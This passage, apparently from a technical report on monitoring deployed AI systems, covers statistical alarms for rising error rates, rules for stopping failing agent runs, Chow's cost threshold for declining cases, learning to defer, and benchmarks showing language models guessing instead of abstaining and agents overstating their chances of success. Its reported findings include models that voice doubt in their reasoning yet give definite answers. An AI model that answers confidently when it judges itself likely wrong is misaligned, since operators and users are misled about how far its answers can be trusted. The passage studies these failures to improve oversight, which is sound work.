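Much current work on these alarms starts from Podkopaev and Ramdas. They argued that a monitor should ignore harmless shifts and raise an alarm only when a chosen measure of error, the *risk*, has risen by more than a tolerance set in advance. Their method has three steps:

1. Use labelled cases from before launch to calculate an upper bound on the original risk.
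2. As new labels arrive, at once or in delayed batches, update an anytime-valid lower bound on the risk since launch.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This holds however the cases change, as long as errors have a maximum size and cases are independent. The open-source library MAPIE includes a version of the method.

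In one experiment, researchers trained a network to read handwritten digits and then distorted the images. Shifting the digits sideways or up and down was the only distortion that consistently raised the error rate by more than the 10-point tolerance. To a person, it looks like the least harmful distortion, so a monitor based on how strange the images looked to people would have ranked the dangers wrongly.

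The method tracks the average risk since launch, so it is slow to detect a late change. Suppose the error rate is 4% for 50 weeks and then 8%, and the tolerance is an increase of one percentage point. The average doesn't pass 5% until about 17 weeks after the change, even if the operator knows every label immediately. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses betting to test the current risk instead of the average.

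### Adding predicted labels

True labels are often scarce, but a second AI model can guess the correct answers to thousands of cases with little effort. Section 3's label-free estimates rely on this kind of information without checking it. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces PPRM, a method that uses a few true labels to correct the guesses.

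Suppose that the second model's guesses imply an error rate of 6% on 1,000 unchecked decisions. Staff check 100 other decisions and find eight errors, where the guesses imply only five. The guesses have missed three errors in 100, so the corrected estimate is 6% + 3% = 9%. In general,

estimated risk = η × G_unchecked + (T_checked − η × G_checked)

where G is the error rate according to the guesses, T is the true error rate, and η sets how far to rely on the guesses. With η = 1 this gives the 9% above, and with η = 0 it ignores the guesses altogether. The estimate is right on average for any η, provided that the operator chooses η from earlier data and picks the checked cases at random.

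PPRM uses these estimates in Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule, and the rule's guarantee still holds however bad the guesses are. Good guesses make the estimates less variable, so the lower bound crosses the limit sooner.

#### What the experiments found

At each time step, the monitor received one case with a true label and 15 without. Zhang and colleagues set a lenient limit of 25% on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter limit would have delayed the alarms.

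In the first test, the researchers gradually added noise to the photographs an image classifier had to label, and a larger network supplied the guesses. The average risk passed the limit at step 600. PPRM raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a monitor that used only true labels. A monitor with no true labels never raised an alarm. When the classifier supplied its own guesses and the measure of error took confidence into account, the alarm came at about step 760 with PPRM and 790 without it.

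They also monitored a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, that answered exam-style questions. From step 200 it received questions it couldn't answer, and its average risk passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with PPRM and 530 with true labels alone. The improvement depended on which model made the guesses. The average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of five models and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1.

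#### Poor guesses and late labels

Those figures come from a version of PPRM that keeps adjusting η. The best η is roughly the covariance between guessed and true errors divided by the variance of the guessed errors, so η falls towards zero when the guesses are uninformative. With inaccurate guesses, the adjusting version did about as well as true labels alone. A version with η fixed at 1 could do worse. With the weakest guesser on the exam questions, the fixed version took 528 steps, which erased nearly all of the advantage.

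A fixed η can hurt because PPRM adds and subtracts guesses, so its estimate for a single step can fall anywhere between −1 and 2, while an ordinary error rate stays between 0 and 1. The bounds have to allow for this wider range, so guesses help only if they reduce variability enough to make up for it.

PPRM needs at least one true label at every step. Zhang and colleagues also tried a variant for labels that arrive only at some steps, and it still outperformed using true labels alone. But the variant's guarantee, unlike PPRM's, depends on an assumption about how well a substitute measure tracks the real errors at steps without labels.

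True labels would still take just as long to arrive. In the example with 1,000 decisions a week, the operator could correct a given week's guesses only after eight weeks. PPRM would shorten the time needed to gather evidence, as a larger supply of labels would. If it cut that time by a fifth, as in the photograph test, it would save one of the 13 weeks and prevent about 40 of the 520 extra errors.

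### Stopping a single agent run

The same mathematics can work on a much shorter timescale. An AI agent may take many steps on one task, and a second model, called a *verifier*, can score the task's chance of success at each step. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) turns those scores into a rule for stopping a run that will probably fail.

The operator starts with a few hundred past runs whose final answers people have marked right or wrong. Simple classifiers trained on half of these runs estimate how much more likely a sequence of scores is in a failed run than in a successful one. This ratio corresponds to the gambler's money. If the ratio were exact, the operator could stop a run when the ratio reached 1/α. Because it is only an estimate, E-valuator uses the other half of the runs to set the threshold. It records the highest ratio each successful run reached and chooses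 a threshold that few of them exceeded.

A simpler rule would stop a run whenever the verifier gives it less than a 1% chance of success. Sadhuka and colleagues show that this can fail even with a perfectly calibrated verifier. Suppose the verifier gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance and the other 1% a 50% chance. Successes are then split almost equally between the two groups, so the rule stops about half of the runs that would have succeeded.

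E-valuator was tested on six sets of mathematics and general questions. On one of them, HotpotQA, false alarms were allowed on up to 40% of successful runs.

| Method | Failing runs stopped | Successful runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's scores alone | 84% | 60% |
| Verifier's scores with a safe threshold | 36% | 12% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |

Stopping early also reduced computation. On a set of competition mathematics problems, E-valuator kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens (the units of text a language model processes). The other verifier-based rules needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy. E-valuator's saving was still modest, since the agent lost accuracy almost in proportion to the tokens it saved.

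A 40% limit on false alarms would be too high for most operators. A 5% limit requires at least 116 successful runs just to set the threshold, and with fewer, the method never stops a run. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the old ones. If an agent starts receiving out-of-scope tasks, its scores may look like those of successful runs, in which case the old threshold gives no protection. E-valuator therefore doesn't replace an alarm on late outcomes, which can show when the verifier itself has stopped working.

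### Watching many types of case

An alarm works much faster when it monitors only the subgroup where the errors are concentrated. For the home insurer, battery claims raise the overall error rate from 4% to 5.4%. With 50 random labels a week, a CUSUM designed for that change with a threshold of 4 needs roughly 1,700 labels, or 35 weeks. A CUSUM on battery claims alone, designed for a rise from 4% to 50%, needs only four or five labels, and two errors in three consecutive claims are enough to set it off. A random sample of 50 claims includes one or two about batteries, so this alarm takes about three weeks. Both times exclude the label delay.

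*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) uses CUSUM in this way to track the share of cancers that a system finds in each group of patients. In simulations, the method detected lasting declines quickly, with few false alarms.

The drawback, as with testing many inputs, is more false alarms. If each of 20 monitors raises one every 95 weeks, the insurer gets one about every five weeks. Raising every threshold by ln 20, or about 3, brings the total back to roughly one in 95 weeks. Detecting the change in batteries then takes only three or four more labels. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), which tests reports of harm from many groups at once, similarly finds that correcting for the number of groups slows detection only modestly. The delay is longer for small changes, and detecting a rise from 4% to 8% would take 184 more labels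 of that type.

Strict limits are also hard to verify. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) monitors a language model with five measures, each tested in both directions, for a total of ten tests. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, each test can have only a 0.5% chance of one. The researchers set the thresholds using two healthy runs, which can only show a false-alarm rate of 0%, 50% or 100%. Healthy runs that they had held back set off false alarms.

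An operator may also want to limit the share of flagged case types that are really fine. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) point out in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that a monitor that will eventually raise a false alarm can't guarantee a low share at whatever moment the operator chooses to stop, because if nothing has changed and the operator stops at the first alarm, every flagged type is a mistake. They propose limiting the error in proportion to the expected monitoring time. For example, an operator who will accept a 10% share of mistakes over an expected 100 weeks can set the limit at 0.1% per week. One of their methods also lowers the evidence needed for each type when several types look bad together, which would help detect a software update that harms many kinds of claim at once.

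### Missed alarms and false alarms

The right threshold depends on how much harm a missed change does compared with a false alarm, so no statistical method can choose it. *KAISEN* (2026), a benchmark for auditing clinical risk models, tried three CUSUM thresholds on 48 simulated runs. The monitor missed changes in one group of patients, where it raised almost no false alarms, and raised false alarms in another, where it missed no changes. *KAISEN* recommends no default threshold and warns that zero false alarms isn't automatically best, because a degraded model keeps scoring patients until an alarm goes off.

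In the example with 1,000 decisions a week, lowering the threshold from 4 to 3 brings the alarm forward by a little over a week and prevents about 50 errors each time the system really gets worse. It also makes false alarms about three times as frequent, at one every 32 weeks. If the operator expects one real deterioration every two years, the lower threshold would prevent about 50 errors in that time but cause about two extra needless investigations. That looks worthwhile if the errors are wrongful refusals of insurance claims, but probably not if they are spelling mistakes in internal memos.

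The operator can ease the trade-off with two thresholds. Passing 2 could trigger a quick audit of 100 recent decisions, and only passing 4 would lead to a full investigation. The lower threshold would cause a needless audit about every nine weeks, but auditing recent decisions avoids the eight-week wait for labels.

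## Setting the rule for when a system should decline a case

A decline rule sends a case to a person when the system isn't likely enough to be right. Setting the rule involves a trade-off similar to the one for an alarm on late outcomes, but the rule applies to each case separately, before the system acts. The alarm covers the whole system and goes off only after errors have accumulated.

### The cost threshold

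Suppose the system has a probability p of deciding a case correctly. If it handles the case, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of an error. If it declines, the operator pays for a review. Declining is cheaper when

(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of a review

which rearranges to

p < 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error)

This rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 published a general analysis of the trade-off between errors and rejections. If an error costs 20 and a review costs 1, in any unit, the system should decline any case where its chance of being right is below 95%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the cost of review varies by case. If a claim needs a site visit that costs 5, the threshold for that claim drops to 75%.

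*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a rule for declining cases only requires knowing whether the true probability is above or below the threshold. With a threshold of 80%, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 88% or 96%.

In an example with 1,000 cases, the system has a 99% chance of being right on each of 800, 90% on each of another 150 and 60% on each of the remaining 50.

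| Cases declined | Share handled | Expected errors | Error rate on handled cases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 43 | 4.3% | 860 |
| The 50 at 60% | 95% | 23 | 2.4% | 510 |
| The 200 at 60% or 90% | 80% | 8 | 1.0% | 360 |
| All | 0% | 0 | – | 1,000 |

With the 95% threshold, the system declines the last two groups, which produces the lowest cost, 360. Reviewers may find this inefficient, because the system would have been right on 165 of the 200 cases they receive. Pressure to lower the threshold is therefore likely even when it is set correctly.

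### Risk and coverage

A system's coverage is the share of cases it handles, and its *selective risk* is the error rate on those cases. On a graph of risk against coverage, the example's line falls from 4.3% risk at 100% coverage to 2.4% at 95% and 1% at 80%. Below 80% coverage the line is flat, because the remaining 800 cases all have the same chance of being right.

This curve shows how well the system's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the curve would be flat at 4.3%. Declining 200 cases would then cost 888, slightly more than declining none.

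Turning the 95% threshold into a requirement that selective risk stay below 5% would be a mistake, because the threshold applies to each case and selective risk is an average. The system in the example meets that requirement without declining anything, since the easy cases keep the average at 4.3%, but the operator pays 860 when it could pay 360.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A limit on average risk does have one advantage, which is that an operator can guarantee it statistically without trusting the system's stated percentages. The confidence scores only have to put cases in a useful order. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a method called Selection with Guaranteed Risk:

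1. Choose the highest acceptable risk, say 2%, and an acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, say 5%.
2. Sort a set of labelled cases by the system's confidence.
3. Try a threshold in the middle, count the errors above it, and calculate an upper bound on the true risk.
4. If the bound is within the limit, lower the threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise raise it. Repeat, halving the range each time.

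As with repeated tests for a shift, the method divides the 5% chance of failure among its attempts. With 1,000 labelled cases, it makes ten attempts, each with a 0.5% chance of failure. If the system got 8 of the 800 most confident cases wrong, its observed risk is 1%, but the upper bound is about 2.3%, which is too high for a 2% limit. With ten times as many labels and the same proportions, the bound would be about 1.3%.

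The proof assumes that the labelled cases are independent draws from the same distribution as the cases the system will later receive. The 5% accounts for an unlucky set of labelled cases, but not for a distribution shift, wrong labels, or an update that changes the confidence scores. Like any limit on average risk, the guarantee also allows a high error rate on a small group.

### A shift that leaves confidence unchanged

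Now suppose the system's true accuracy on the first group falls from 99% to 93%, while its stated confidence stays at 99%. The rule still accepts those 800 cases, which now produce 56 errors at a cost of 1,120. The 200 reviews bring the total to 1,320, more than the 1,000 it would cost to review every case.

The damage depends on whether accuracy has crossed the threshold. At 96% accuracy, the stated confidence would still be wrong, but accepting the cases would still be right, and the total would be 840. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule performs badly when the probability estimates contain significant errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each class. That can help with an error the operator has already measured, but the new thresholds also go out of date when the cases change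 again.

### What the decline rate shows

The decline rate is a leading indicator because it is available immediately and doesn't require labels. A sudden rise usually means that the system is receiving more cases on which its confidence is low, and an operator should find out what those cases are. A fall is harder to interpret because the cases may have become easier, or a new version of the system may be more accurate or just more confident.

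A steady rate of declined cases is weak evidence that a system is still competent. In the example, the rate is 20% both before and after the shift, while errors on the handled cases rise from 8 to 56. The home insurer's system reports 90% confidence on battery claims and gets half of them wrong. With a threshold of 95%, it would decline all of those claims and the rate would rise, but with a threshold of 85%, it would accept them all and the rate would hardly change. The rate can also stay level because two changes cancel out, so the operator should split it by type of case.

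The reviews won't reveal the problem, because they label only the cases the system declined and the new errors are all among the cases it accepted. The operator also needs to audit a random sample of accepted cases. If staff check 100 of them and treat four or more errors as a warning, they have a 93% chance of getting the warning after this shift and a 2% chance before it.

### Groups for which declining makes things worse

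Declining the least confident cases normally raises average accuracy on the rest, but it does not raise accuracy for every group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues first reported this effect in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). They trained standard classifiers on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, and measured accuracy for each group as the classifiers declined more cases.

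Average accuracy improved on all five. For the group with the lowest accuracy, the results were much worse:

- On a set of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, accuracy fell as the system declined more.
- On three datasets, including one of chest X-rays, it sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell.
- On pairs of sentences, it rose from 65% to 75% when the system declined half of all cases. The next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

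The cause is confident error. In the X-ray data, the task was to detect fluid around the lung, which doctors commonly treat with a chest tube. A classifier can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid, and it will then be confidently wrong about patients who have fluid but no tube. These are the patients who may not have been treated yet.

Declining cases can lower a system's accuracy on the cases it still answers. Suppose a system gets 45 of a group's 100 cases right and 55 wrong, and is confident on 15 of the right ones and 35 of the wrong ones. If it declines the 50 cases it isn't confident on, its accuracy on the cases it answers from this group drops from 45% to 30%.

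Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with a hypothetical rule that made the same number of right and wrong predictions but spread them without regard to group. The real classifiers did substantially worse than this rule on the worst-performing group. When the researchers used a training method that aims for similar accuracy across groups, declining cases helped every group, but the method requires a group label for each training case.

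Out-of-scope cases can be such a group, and an operator often can't retrain the system. The operator can still make it decline certain types of case, whatever its stated confidence. If the insurer's system is right on half of the battery claims, each one it handles has an expected cost of 10, compared with 1 for a review. The insurer should have the system decline to handle any battery claims until a new version does better. This works only for types of case that someone has already identified.

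### Overloaded reviewers

Chow's rule assigns every review the same penalty and assumes that it ends in a correct decision. But reviewers with too many cases may work more slowly or less carefully. At the software company that doubled its code output, for instance, people reviewed a smaller share of the changes.

Suppose the reviewers can't handle 200 declined cases properly and, in their hurry, get 10% wrong. Each review then costs 1 plus an expected 2 for errors, and the total cost rises from 360 to 760. If the system declines only the 50 hardest cases, and the lighter load lets the reviewers be accurate again, the total is 510. The operator would save money by lowering the threshold, although hiring another reviewer might save more.

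If the number of reviews is fixed, the operator can set the rule to fit that number. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a model by Pietraszek that minimises the cost of errors while keeping the decline rate below a set limit. With capacity for 100 reviews, the system in the example should decline all 50 of the cases at 60%, where a review saves an expected 7, and 50 of those at 90%, where it saves an expected 1.

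If the system always reaches its limit on declined cases, the decline rate stays constant however the cases change. The operator should then chart the confidence level below which the system declines a case. When more cases are difficult, that level will fall, because uncertain cases that would once have gone to a reviewer no longer fit within the limit.

### Learning to defer

Even a reviewer with plenty of time makes mistakes, and they may be on the same cases that the system finds hard. *Learning to defer* takes this into account. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with the idea of including the human expert's decisions in the cost. If h is the chance that the expert decides a given case correctly, the system should decline when

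p < h − (cost of a review / cost of an error)

If the expert is always right (h = 100%), this is Chow's rule. If h is 98%, the threshold in the example falls from 95% to 93%. If the system has a 60% chance of being right on a case and the expert has a 62% chance, the system should keep the case, because the two-percentage-point gain from review is worth only 0.4 and the review costs 1.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, jointly train a system to answer cases and to decide when to defer to an expert. The system can then concentrate on the cases the expert tends to get wrong, and the pair can do better than either alone. Since the true loss is hard to minimise directly, they minimise a substitute and show that, with enough data, this leads to the best rule.

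That data is hard to get because the operator needs cases for which it knows both the correct answer and what the expert decided, preferably without having seen the system's answer. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) reduces the number of cases needed by choosing those most informative about where the expert errs.

Adding more experts can also reduce accuracy. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) tested methods on photographs that real people had labelled. The accuracy of one existing method fell from 89% with 5 people to 47% with 20, while a new method that trains the two parts separately remained stable. All of these methods also depend on the experts performing as they did when the training records were collected. If those records come from a quiet month, the system will defer too often to people who are now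 overworked.

### Why language models guess

Language models tend to guess, which makes a rule for declining harder to apply. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute this tendency partly to how developers test the models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined were graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, offered partial credit but might still have scored "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors.

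They propose stating a threshold t in the question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds t. This is Chow's rule in another form. At a threshold of 95%, the penalty is 19 points. A right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero, so a wrong answer is 20 points worse than a right one and "I don't know" is one point worse. These differences match the costs of an error and a review in the example.

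*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) updated the argument with experiments on 4,326 short factual questions. The table compares two OpenAI models. The last column is calculated from the others by subtracting one point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score per 100 questions with a penalty of 1 |
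|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini looks slightly better, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Still, OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy, so the incentive to guess doesn't always win. (Three of the paper's four authors work or worked at OpenAI.)

The researchers also tested a simple remedy in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. With a penalty of one point per error, this raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy, because accuracy fell from 49% to 42%.

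Stating the threshold was of limited help. In February 2026 the researchers gave four leading models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. The models generally abstained more at higher thresholds, but at 75% and 90% all four scored lower than if they had never answered.

### Questions with no good answer

Some questions have no definite answer as asked, and more knowledge wouldn't help. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give the example of a dog owner who has been told to give 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks for the dose without mentioning the dog's weight. They collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including questions with false premises, missing details or answers that nobody knows. They tested 20 models on these questions and had another language model judge whether each reply abstained.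 The judge agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and training models to reason step by step made them worse. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from, even on mathematics and science questions. Letting one reasoning model reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions but left abstention the same or made it worse. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have some internal recognition that a problem is unsolvable but don't abstain.

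A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model, without making them abstain much more often on answerable questions. Adding such a prompt is an easy first step for an operator, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it addresses the underlying weakness.

Unlike an unanswerable question, an out-of-scope case might be easy for a better system or a human to answer. *PhantomBench* (2026) provides a partial link between the two. It asks models about concepts that don't exist and finds that their behaviour reliably predicts how they handle real but rare concepts.

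The models in AbstentionBench are now old, but newer ones still have trouble abstaining when they should. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models as agents on 263 pairs of tasks, scoring them jointly on acting when they should act and abstaining when they should abstain. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same. On average, accuracy was 21 percentage points higher when the right choice was to act than when it was to abstain. The models were no more reliable at abstaining from tasks that would change something than from tasks that only looked up information. An agent's ability to forecast its own success is related, but it needs to be tested separately.

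### Applying the threshold outside the model

The evidence on stated confidence is more encouraging. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored how well their stated confidence matched their results. Two models did better than the human tester, and more reasoning generally helped, although newer models weren't always better calibrated. One person is a weak baseline, but the result suggests that a model may be able to estimate its chance of being right and still fail to act on that estimate.

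Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, examined this gap in 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the figure rose to 91%. With that line in place, however, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. The models responded to the wording, not the threshold, so their high abstention rate did not show that they were following the rule.

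By Moon's account, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also found that models barely changed how often they abstained as the stated penalty rose, and that applying a threshold to their stated confidence afterwards gave better results. Developers can try to train a model to follow any threshold it is given, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes the difficulties with earlier attempts.

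An operator can avoid the problem by having ordinary software apply the threshold. In Moon's version, the model always answers and then estimates the probability that its answer is correct. The software corrects that estimate using labelled questions and withholds the answer if the corrected estimate is below the threshold. With thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, this setup answered 46%, 17% and 4% of questions. At 50% it clearly outscored the prompt with the added line, but at the higher thresholds the differences were small or uncertain.

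Those results relied on labels from the same set of questions the system was tested on. When Moon calibrated the system on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, using a threshold of 75%, it answered 29% of them and scored worse than it would have by never answering. This is the same kind of failure as in the 1,000-case example, but on real questions. When the two sets were swapped, the system became too cautious, which did less harm.

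The number of labels needed may be manageable. For one 7-billion-parameter model, 200 labelled questions were enough to score better than never answering at the 75% threshold, but 100 were not. Increasing the number to 2,540 improved the score only slightly.

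## Testing whether an agent knows its limits

Confidence is harder to get right for an agent than for a system that gives one answer, because errors build up over many steps. To settle a claim, an agent might read the policy, request an invoice, email a contractor and issue a payment. If each of 30 steps has a 97% chance of going right and any mistake ruins the task, the agent succeeds 40% of the time. If it estimates a 99% chance per step, it will expect to succeed 74% of the time, so an error of two percentage points per step becomes 34 points over the task. Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, so this calculation understates their success rate, but they can also build on an early mistake for hours.

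An agent can forecast its success at three points. A forecast before the task helps the operator decide whether to give the agent the task. One during the task could trigger an early stop, and one afterwards could determine whether a person checks the result.

### Ranking tasks and stating the right odds

*Discrimination* is how well forecasts separate successes from failures. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving them all leaves it unchanged but alters calibration.

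Suppose that two agents attempt the same ten tasks, and each completes four.

| Agent | Forecast for its 4 successes | Forecast for its 6 failures | Average forecast | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 85% | 89% | 1 |
| B | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.5 |

Agent A is overconfident by 49 points, but its forecasts perfectly separate the tasks it completes from those it fails. An operator with labelled results can therefore correct for the overconfidence by setting the cutoff at 90%. Agent B is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts are useless for choosing which tasks to give it, whatever the cutoff.

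The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. A scores 0.43 and B scores 0.24, so an operator who looked only at Brier scores would pick B, even though its forecasts can't separate the tasks it will complete from the ones it will fail.

### Confidence that grows during the work

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on Llama, GPT and Claude models. In the first, models predicted their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. All were overconfident, though most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. More capable models made better predictions only within the Claude family.

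The second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. Each model was offered nine work contracts in a row and could decline any of them. It earned $1 for a success and lost $1 for a failure, and it could see how its earlier contracts had turned out. The researchers chose tasks so that each model had a 50% chance of being able to do the next one. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while a model that perfectly predicted its own success would average 50 cents per contract offered.

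All the models were still overconfident by the ninth contract. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more as they went on, mainly by declining more contracts. Their AUROC rose only slightly. They could already roughly distinguish harder tasks from easier ones, but an agent that accepts nearly every contract makes little use of that ability. Showing an agent its past failures is therefore worth trying, though it may not work for every model.

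The models' decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts, so poor forecasts caused most of the losses. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that models barely respond to a stated penalty, because the contract experiment kept the payoffs fixed.

In the third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults. They had up to 70 tool calls (actions such as opening a file or running a command) and gave a new forecast after each one. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became substantially less so, although the researchers had expected the forecasts to improve. Models with extra reasoning did no better than the others.

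The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they later completed, so AUROC improved at first. Their confidence then gradually rose on tasks they later failed, and AUROC dropped below its starting value. A rule that stops an agent when its confidence falls would miss many of these failures.

### Forecasts before and after the task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues used one copy of a model to write code and another to forecast whether the code would work. They chose 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 100 lines across four files. When forecasting before the task, the forecaster could read the existing code but not run or change it. When forecasting afterwards, it could also read the proposed solution. In a variant of the later forecast, the researchers told it to look for bugs first.

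| Model | Success rate | Average forecast after | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For all three models, forecasts made before the task distinguished successes from failures better than ordinary reviews made after it, even though the forecaster had less information. None of the differences is statistically significant on its own. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval for the forecasts' discrimination score runs from 0.50 to 0.75.

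This may be because a tidy solution looks convincing whether or not it works. On a task about a web browser's dark mode, the forecaster first gave a 45% chance of success, citing the risk of getting the exact name of a setting wrong. After seeing the code, the forecaster raised this to 82%, but the code failed. An operator should therefore keep the first forecast rather than overwrite it with a later one.

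Forecasts of success mostly fell during the task, unlike those of the Sonnet models. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast dropped from 58% when the task was a quarter done to 17% when it was three-quarters done, below its actual success rate. But forecasts fell by similar amounts on successes and failures, so the drop was a poor warning of failure. The two studies used different tasks and models, and Barkan and colleagues had each agent assess its own progress. An operator can't assume that either pattern will hold for another agent.

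#### Why looking for bugs helps

Asking the agent to look for bugs produced the best calibration. Kaddour and colleagues measured this by *expected calibration error*, which groups similar forecasts and averages the gap between each group's forecasts and its success rate. The error fell from 42 to 30 points for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 37 to 24 for Claude Opus 4.5. The bug-finding reviews cost about 52 cents each, compared with 23 cents for ordinary reviews.

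For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered confidence about equally in good and bad code. A statistical correction of the ordinary forecasts worked much better, reducing the error to 1 point. But because the AUROC was 0.58, most corrected forecasts must be close to the 35% average, so they are nearly as unhelpful as agent B's. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 lowered their confidence more on bad code, which would be an improvement, but the difference could be due to chance.

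Asking several models is also an unreliable safeguard. Before the task, all three models agreed on whether the code would pass in 87% of cases, but they were right in only 13% of those. When told to look for bugs, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those.

Claude Opus 4.5's calibration error was 14 points on the multiple-choice questions in *ConfidenceBench*, compared with 37 when it reviewed code. Part of the gap is probably because the coding tasks were harder. It got about 75% of the questions right but solved only 27% of the coding tasks, so it had more room to be overconfident on the coding tasks.

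### Smaller models are further off

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared GLM-5.2, a leading model with downloadable weights, with two models small enough to run on a consumer device. The tasks were command-line jobs such as configuring systems and repairing software. Each model predicted its own success from the task description alone.

| Model | Excess confidence on TBLite | Excess confidence on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (harder) |
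|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 points | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 22 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 points | 41 points |

On the harder benchmark, Qwen3.5-9B's success rate fell from 42% to about 22%, while its average forecast of success fell from roughly 80% to 63%. The forecast therefore fell almost as much as the success rate, but it was far too high to begin with.

On one task, both GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. An operator who switches to a smaller model therefore needs to retest the confidence cutoff.

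Small models are also worse at recognising good work. Each model reviewed 32 attempts at every TBLite task, all by Qwen3.5-9B, and had to choose the one most likely to have worked. Choosing at random would find a successful attempt on 42% of tasks, and choosing perfectly would find one on 85%. Qwen3.5-9B found one on 54% and GLM-5.2 on 65%, so a stronger reviewer helps but still misses many good solutions.

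Another weakness is that an agent may recognize hard tasks but struggle to tell which attempts at the same task are failing. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested an older 7-billion-parameter model on simulated household chores. The model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.88 when comparing steps from different tasks, but only 0.65 when comparing steps from different attempts at the same task. Simply treating later steps as less promising did better on the same-task comparison, with an AUROC of 0.75.

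### Preferring its own work

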